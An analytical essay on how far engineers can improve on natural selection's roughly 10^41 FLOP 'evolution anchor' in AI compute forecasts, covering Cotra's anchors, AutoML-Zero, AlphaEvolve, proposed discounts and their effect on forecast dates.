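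A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. In "the council rejected the plan because it cost too much", the query for "it" might match the key for "plan" most closely. The name of this operation, attention, comes from psychology, but the calculation doesn't copy a known brain circuit. Researchers noticed only later that it is equivalent to the update rule of one type of Hopfield network, a model of memory.

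Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues against building human knowledge into AI systems. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers had repeatedly built in what people knew about the subject. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could take advantage of more computation, eventually did better. He concluded that developers should build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

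Image recognition provides some support for his view. In 2020 Google researchers cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer with very little built-in knowledge about images. When they trained it on about 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with about 300 million it did better. The convolutional design, borrowed from the visual cortex, therefore made up for a large amount of missing data, but developers could do without it once they had enough.

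The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that convolutional networks succeeded partly because people had built in the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in an image. "The Bitter Lesson" also doesn't imply that insight is useless. Someone had to invent the transformer, which proved valuable largely because it made good use of more computation. The insights that last seem to be mostly about how to learn, and these replace evolution's outer loop, the search for better learning systems.

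### Byrnes's argument that people will write the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people will design the learning algorithm for human-level AI themselves and use automated search only to tune its settings, such as the number of layers. He points out that engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of flying machines. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms, including convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning. They wrote all the many parts of AlphaStar's learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings.

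The time needed for testing is another reason to expect human insight to guide the search. Byrnes thinks an early version of such an algorithm would probably need weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year, to learn enough for a useful test. If each test took a month and only showed whether the new version was better, ten years of tests in sequence would provide at most 120 bits of information. That could be enough to choose good settings, but far too little to specify a new learning algorithm from scratch. Parallel tests and small models would provide more information, but with results arriving so slowly, programmers would surely examine each one and think about what to change.

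Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by blind search to run slowly. If the search takes place inside a large neural network and the best solution needs to store and look up facts, the network might imitate a memory by multiplying large grids of numbers, although the computer's memory chip does this far faster. A programmer who understood the algorithm would use the chip. He thinks the difference in speed could be many orders of magnitude, in addition to the computation needed for the search.

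He acknowledges that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, is a partial exception because it can do in-context learning, an ability nobody designed. He doubts that this kind of learning would be enough by itself for human-level AI.

His argument against blind search is strong, but it mostly considers two options, human design and a search whose results nobody understands. Language models that write code offer a third option, because they can propose changes automatically and produce programs that people can read and that run efficiently on ordinary hardware.

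### Search with and without insight

The best-known attempt to evolve a learning algorithm with very little human design is *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020). It gave an evolutionary algorithm 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught in school, up to but not including calculus. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. All three began empty. In each cycle, the search removed the oldest program, picked ten others at random, copied the best of them and usually mutated the copy.

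Even for fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million outperformed a standard method. Evolutionary search found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder problems. In a test with a narrower set of operations, it reinvented backpropagation for a two-layer network.

The main experiments each used 10,000 processes for five days. Real and colleagues report speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so one experiment could have tested about 10^13 programs. The best program found sorted small photographs into two classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a human-designed two-layer network. The search had rediscovered several techniques that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input and averaging the weights. It could not have found convolution, because the available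 operations could not express it.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) replaces random edits with language models, which receive earlier programs and their scores and then suggest specific changes to the code. It tests new programs in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can spend about 100 compute-hours testing each one. To find its method for multiplying 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers, it started with a standard gradient-based method and improved the program through 15 successive mutations. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's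 published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on DeepMind's own software.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent run experiments on its own for two days. The agent edited a 630-line program that trained a small language model, with a fixed time limit for each experiment. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied these changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Critics said he had rediscovered older methods of automated machine learning. He replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

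| Search | Source of the changes | Candidates | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Random edits | About 10^13 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| FunSearch (2023) | Small language models | Millions | Up to 20 minutes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Large language models | Thousands | Up to about 100 compute-hours |
| Karpathy's agent (2026) | AI agent | 700 | About 4 minutes |

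The ratio between 10^13 and 700 doesn't measure the value of insight, because these searches had different goals and AutoML-Zero started from empty programs, while the others started from something that already worked. The fall from FunSearch's millions of proposals to AlphaEvolve's thousands is a better comparison, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Fewer candidates also don't necessarily mean less computation. At 100 compute-hours each, 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, about 40% of the 1.2 million processor-hours used in one main AutoML-Zero experiment. Insight let AlphaEvolve's developers run a few long tests instead of trillions of very short ones, which matters because many important questions can't be answered in a thousandth of a second.

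People still supplied much of the insight in these searches. Karpathy, for example, chose the measure of success and wrote the agent's instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### How much computation the human search used

We can make a rough estimate of the computation that researchers' brains have used to develop AI. Assume 100,000 researchers who each work for ten years, at 2,000 hours a year. That is 7.2 × 10^7 seconds each. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain:

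10^5 researchers × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^28 FLOP

This is 13 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. The number of researchers is an assumption, and the figure for the brain's computing speed is very uncertain. Joe Carlsmith, whose report Cotra relied on, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. That range puts the estimate at about 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP.

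This estimate also leaves out the researchers' growing up and education. At 10^24 FLOP for each life up to age 32, these add 10^29 FLOP, more than the researchers' work itself. It also omits the computers that ran their experiments and the earlier scientists who developed calculus, neuroscience and microchips. A comparison with natural selection would have to include the evolution of the researchers' brains too, as it would for human data. The search may also take more researchers and more years.

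On the other hand, much of the work was probably unnecessary, because research groups often duplicate one another's results or pursue ideas that fail.

Human insight reduces the number of tests a search needs, but thinking of a good test can take far more computation than running a poor one. If each AutoML-Zero process performed 10^10 FLOP per second, one main experiment used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single researcher's brain uses that much in 12 hours.

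The 10^28 FLOP hardly matters for forecasting how much computing power developers must buy while people do the thinking. But if AI agents take over the research, developers will have to supply the computation for the ideas as well as the experiments. If the agents needed as much computation as the brain does, the thinking alone would take about 3,000 times the computation used to train PaLM.

### Evolved and engineered products

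Human insight may need few tests to produce something that works, but evolved products are often much more efficient. One of several examples in Christiano's comparison, which Cotra used, is a dialysis machine that draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of roughly 170 watts. He guesses that the kidneys it replaces use about half a watt, so the machine needs over 300 times as much power. He also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much energy to make, but he got that number by converting its price into energy, and the price covers many other things.

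Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than plants do, by one estimate. But the fastest-growing water plants can double in about half a day, while a panel takes about 4,000 days to produce energy worth its price, which is nearly four orders of magnitude longer.

The comparison of conversion rates also depends on what counts as the plant's output. One forum comment, *Do you have a source in mind for photosynthesis efficiency?*, says plants convert 28% of sunlight into ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and 9% into sugar. Ordinary solar panels convert about 20% into electricity. They are therefore more efficient than plants if the output is sugar, but less efficient if it is ATP, which is arguably the closer equivalent of electricity.

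Cotra raised some of her estimates because of this evidence. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, her adjustments for the greater efficiency of biological systems ranged from about 10 to 1,000.

Christiano's list may even overstate how well engineers do. A replacement organ that used a hundred times as much energy as the original would often be useless, so nobody builds one and it never appears in the comparison. But the list also compares machines by energy use, which animals had to economise on and engineers often didn't. An airliner uses far more fuel than a bird, but carries hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency, so they show only the minimum of what is possible.

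Engineers can also close gaps with biology quickly. Christiano estimates that processors became about 1,000 times more energy-efficient between 2000 and the late 2010s, leaving them one or two orders of magnitude behind the brain. That gain closed more than half of the original gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

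## How large a discount forecasters have applied

Many forecasters think engineers search far more efficiently than natural selection does, but few have published a number for the difference. Some have given a range too wide to constrain a forecast. Others have left the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP and given it less weight instead of choosing a discount.

### The published figures

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that re-running evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. They thought the argument might need efficiency gains of up to thirty orders of magnitude, but could not say whether engineers would gain "5 or 10 or 25".

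Those three numbers reflect ignorance more than estimation. Taking five orders of magnitude off the top of their range for the whole year, about 10^51 FLOP, leaves 10^46. Taking 25 off the bottom, about 10^38, leaves 10^13. By Cotra's estimate, a human brain does that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so 10^13 FLOP is obviously too little.

The bottom of their range may itself be a slip. Their least detailed model needs about 1 FLOP per second for each neuron. With 10^25 neurons, and a billion years compressed into one, that gives:

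10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second

This is a thousand times their lower figure. By this arithmetic, the lowest total is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, slightly above the evolution anchor.

Cotra applied no discount to her central estimate, although she thought there were "relatively straightforward ways" to improve on evolution. Engineers could use less noisy tests and smaller populations, since the size of a natural population depends on what its habitat can support, not what a search needs. She assumed that if the evolution anchor was the right guide, a transformative model would need about 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, give or take about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail towards smaller amounts.

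She gave several reasons for this. She might have left out some of evolution's computation, such as the work of the cells that came before true neurons, and she called her decision "an easy fudge" to make up for that. Some machine learning researchers would argue that even 10^41 is too little. Another of her estimates, for training a very large network by gradient descent on tasks lasting months or years, was already as low as 10^38. The evolution anchor is for people who expect engineers' methods to be less efficient than that, so it would be odd for a discount to push it lower.

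Another of her anchors contains an implicit discount. The genome anchor supposes that engineers search among compact designs, as evolution did, but train them as they train neural networks. A model of this kind would have as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, and each training example would cover about five years of experience. With one example per parameter:

10^16 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 examples ≈ 10^33 FLOP

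Cotra's median, calculated with a more detailed formula for the amount of data, is about 3 × 10^33, or 7.5 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the assumption that engineers can search much more efficiently by using gradients.

Cotra gave the genome anchor only a 10% chance of being the best guide. If it were right, developers could have trained a model to learn new video games quickly for about $2.25 million, but by 2020 nobody had managed this despite several attempts.

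She also allowed for algorithms to improve after 2020, halving the computation needed every two to three years up to a limit that differs between anchors. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, these gains stop after about 45 years. That allows 15 to 22 halvings, so the limit would be between 4.5 and 7 orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt lowered the anchor by using the energy that a human needs for an operation. Erdil's earlier energy-based estimate had used the minimum that physics requires. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed that a joule used by a human body yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. Their upper bound is about 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the whole body's energy use and 6 × 10^40 based on the brain's alone. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 respectively.

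These ceilings depend on more than the brain's efficiency. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP per second needs 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, so a billion years of that energy would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published ceilings are more than six orders of magnitude lower, apparently because they exclude a lot of energy that had nothing to do with evolution's computation. Ahuja and Schmidt presented their work as an unpolished draft, and it supports 10^41 as a reasonable order of magnitude more strongly than it supports 2 × 10^40 as a firm maximum. Their figure only revises the estimate of what evolution did, so it isn't a discount for better search.

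They also collected other people's criticisms of the anchor. Erdil estimated how much to add to it in case Earth was lucky. Using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligent life depends on several very unlikely steps, he arrived at an increase of up to six orders of magnitude. But he thought no increase was needed if the relevant abilities all evolved in the last 10 million years, because the model would put the last unlikely step about 300 million years ago. Jennifer Lin argued that a re-run would have to search a space of possible brains as varied as evolution's, which nobody knows how to define. Marius Hobbhahn argued in the other direction that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the anchor should get a weight of 3% instead of 10%.

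| Source | Starting point | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP | Down by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with no preference | Engineers can avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10^41 | None at the median | Possible savings offset possible omissions |
| Cotra, genome anchor | 10^41 | Down by about 7.5 orders (implicit) | Gradient training of a compact design |
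| Ahuja and Schmidt | 10^41 | Ceiling down by a factor of five | Energy available on Earth |
| Erdil | 10^41 | Up by as much as 6 orders | Earth may have been lucky |
| Sempere | 10^41 | Up by an unknown amount | Simulating the environment |
| Hobbhahn | Weight of 10% | Weight of 3% | Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient |

The figure of 10^41 is often misquoted. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gave it as 10^43 in 2022, and his 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. The second error, a factor of 10,000, is larger than some proposed corrections.

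### Why the savings do not multiply

Assigning a factor to each of evolution's handicaps and multiplying the factors badly overstates the discount when avoiding several handicaps removes the same tests, because those tests are counted more than once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a blind search has to make 1,000 improvements to a system with 100,000 adjustable numbers. For each improvement it tries 100,000 variants, one for each number. It tests each variant for 100 lifetimes, because luck obscures the result, and a lifetime takes 10^12 FLOP. The total is:

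1,000 × 100,000 × 100 × 10^12 = 10^22 FLOP

An engineer can do better in several ways.

| Method | Computation (FLOP) | Saving compared with blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Score the ability directly, so that one lifetime per variant is enough | 10^20 | 100 |
| Take the direct score after a thousandth of a lifetime | 10^17 | 100,000 |
| Calculate the gradient of that short score, at five times the computation of one test | 5 × 10^12 | 2 billion |

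A forecaster who found these savings in three separate papers and multiplied them would get a discount of 2 × 10^16. That would leave 500,000 FLOP for the whole search, but a single short test takes a billion FLOP.

The mistake is counting the same saving more than once, because each saving already includes the ones above it. A short test needs a direct score, because an animal that has lived for a thousandth of its life has no offspring to count. Backpropagation also needs a direct score, and that score must be smooth. The saving from not repeating 100 lifetimes can therefore be counted only once, whichever method it is attributed to.

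Now suppose that someone has recorded another system that already has the ability, and that training a network to copy the recordings takes 10^11 FLOP. That is 10^11 times less than the 10^22 FLOP blind search would take, but only 50 times less than the 5 × 10^12 FLOP gradient search would take. The engineer runs neither search, so the compute they would have taken doesn't affect the total. The 10^11 FLOP already includes the savings from using gradients and a direct objective to do the copying.

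Imitation saves much less compute if it covers only part of the ability. If the recordings cover 90% of it and gradient search has to find the rest, the remaining tenth takes 5 × 10^11 FLOP, five times as much as the copying, and the total is only about eight times lower than for gradient search alone. If only blind search can find the last tenth, that tenth takes 10^21 FLOP, and the whole discount shrinks from 10^11 to 10. A discount for human-level AI could therefore depend mostly on the few abilities that engineers can neither copy nor train directly.

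The safer method is to pick a complete route to the goal, estimate its total computation and compare that with the anchor. Cotra did roughly this. Most of her hypotheses describe a way to train a model, and she estimated how much computation each would take. This method avoids multiplying savings that overlap, but each estimate is only as reliable as the guess about which route would work.

### Ceiling, irrelevant number or underestimate

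Cotra treats the anchor as a soft upper bound. She estimates the probability that each of her hypotheses is the best guide to the minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms. In the table, short tasks last seconds to minutes, medium tasks last hours to days, and long tasks last months to years.

| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
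| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 13 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 10 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 7.5 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 6.5 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 3 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 0 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

This table is the closest thing to a published probability distribution for the discount. It puts 65% probability on hypotheses at least 6.5 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Cotra told Daniel Filan in an interview that the model's estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

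Her 90% confidence in the ceiling rests partly on how much computation 10^41 FLOP is. That much could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any in 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, because hardly anyone had considered one. She could see how someone might defend a 25% chance that the ceiling is too low, but not a 50% chance.

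Karnofsky defends this way of using the anchors in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with critics about most of the method's specific weaknesses but still finds it useful.

Yudkowsky thinks the size of the discount is irrelevant. As Astral Codex Ten paraphrases him, researchers in a laboratory and nematodes eating one another are such different ways of designing things that it makes no sense to estimate one from the other. Telescopes and eyes both form images, for example, but they differ by many orders of magnitude in nearly every respect that matters. He also expected new paradigms in AI to make any forecast based on existing algorithms obsolete. According to the same post, he did offer one comparison, with some embarrassment, placing the proper anchor for training compute somewhere between evolution and a human childhood.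 On Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

His objection is strong against treating 10^41 as a central estimate, since engineers have no reason to copy evolution's method, but weaker against treating it as an upper bound. If a known method works, engineers would switch to another only if it were better, so the known method still limits how much computation they need.

Events have supported Yudkowsky's view of when AI would arrive more than his view of how. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the kind of paradigm shift he described had not occurred by early 2026, but that his broader reasoning held up, because he expected AI before 2050 through either existing methods or new ones. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a reply from Shulman and others that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after it becomes available. If that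 is right, new paradigms mostly result from growing computation and don't make computation useless as a measure.

The ceiling holds only if engineers could repeat what evolution did with 10^41 FLOP. Sempere objects that this figure leaves out the environment. Each worm would need a simulated world, and the correction for this ranges from trivial to a factor of 50 million. Applying both the largest correction and Erdil's six orders of magnitude for luck would give about 5 × 10^54 FLOP. Corrections of this size could cancel a large discount.

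Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between what it took evolution to produce human intelligence and what it would take people to simulate an evolution-like process with modern technology. Sempere's objection matters a great deal for the second question, but hardly at all to a developer who trains one large model on text. The anchor can describe a method known to work, which needs an uncertain and perhaps enormous amount of computation, or it can roughly indicate how much computation an unproven method might need. A forecaster who combines the confidence of the first reading with the low computation of the second is too confident that the estimate is an upper bound.

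### The gap between the anchor and actual training runs

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by outside estimates, 14 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. At the anchor's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, such a run equals about 50 seconds of evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison for GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds. If training computation has kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs of 2026 use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which narrows the gap only slightly.

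Whether the gap shows efficiency depends on what the models can do, because a useless model would leave the same gap.

If current systems count as human-level, engineers needed at least 14 orders of magnitude less computation for the final training run than evolution used in total. This comparison overstates the engineers' advantage because it leaves out the experiments that came before the run and the search that produced the human text the models learned from. If the experiments used 100 times as much computation as the final run, including them would reduce the discount to at least 12 orders of magnitude.

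If current systems do not count as human-level, they show only that about 5 × 10^26 FLOP is not enough with the methods of 2025. The real requirement could be ten times higher, which would leave a discount of 13 orders of magnitude, or it could be close to the anchor itself, depending on whether the missing abilities need only a little more training or a long search.

An AI system can be ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that in early 2026 AI systems could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and were becoming able to do more of those that take hours. Cotra's threshold, an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, differs from human-level performance on tests. A forecaster who uses her anchor should keep to one definition, since a system could meet one and not the other.

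Cotra's 10^41 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020, so it cannot be compared directly with the compute used in later training runs. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as the 2026 review reports, then five years of progress made each FLOP 243 times as effective. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would therefore be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still 12 orders of magnitude below 10^41. The 2025 run's equivalent of 10^29 FLOP is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and below those of all her other anchors. If such runs have not produced transformative AI, the lifetime anchor looks less likely, but the evolution anchor is hardly affected.

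### How much the discount moves the dates

In Cotra's model, the evolution anchor has only a small effect on the overall forecast, though it gives a much later date when used alone. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the full model gives a 50% chance that developers can afford the necessary computation by about 2052. The evolution anchor alone reaches 50% only around 2090 and stays there, because by then the model allows for almost no further gains in algorithms or hardware prices.

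Epoch AI puts the overall chance by 2050 at about 47%. Since the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%, removing it and spreading its weight over the other anchors would raise the chance to at most 52%. A discount so large that the anchor's computation was certain to be affordable by 2050 would raise the chance from 47% to at most 57%. Hobbhahn's change in weight would matter even less.

How fast developers gain effective computation, meaning FLOP adjusted for better algorithms, matters much more. Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The 2026 review uses John Crox's analysis of Epoch's data, which puts the real growth at 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient. Developers gain an order of magnitude every 1.8 years at the first rate and about every year at the second.

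The next table shows the difference with a simplified calculation that starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and keeps each rate constant.

| Computation needed with 2020 algorithms | Discount from the evolution anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP | None | 2052 | 2037 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 6 orders of magnitude | 2042 | 2032 |

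Neither growth rate can last for decades, so these dates are not forecasts. Spending, for instance, has to level off, and Cotra limits the largest training run to 1% of the richest country's GDP. But the table shows why the argument over the discount has had less effect than the discount's size suggests. Without any discount, faster growth brings the date forward by 15 years. A discount of six orders of magnitude brings it forward by about 11 years if growth is slow and six years if it is fast.

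Cotra's error came mainly from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, than on easy ones such as matching an old image classifier.

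Crox also put the new growth figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the original forecast very close to current expectations. Removing all of Cotra's anchors except the one for a brain-sized network and tasks lasting hours to days would barely have changed the forecast. This is evidence about which input mattered in the model, but it doesn't confirm the 2030 date, because a forecast can match current opinion and still be wrong.

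The discount also overlaps with the rate of algorithmic progress, because a forecaster can count a better architecture under either one. Suppose a forecaster lowers the anchor by five orders of magnitude for the insights that researchers will have over the next decade, and then assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Ten years of that progress is a factor of 59,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude, so the forecast counts almost all of those insights twice. Cotra avoided this by estimating requirements for 2020 algorithms and treating every later improvement as progress.
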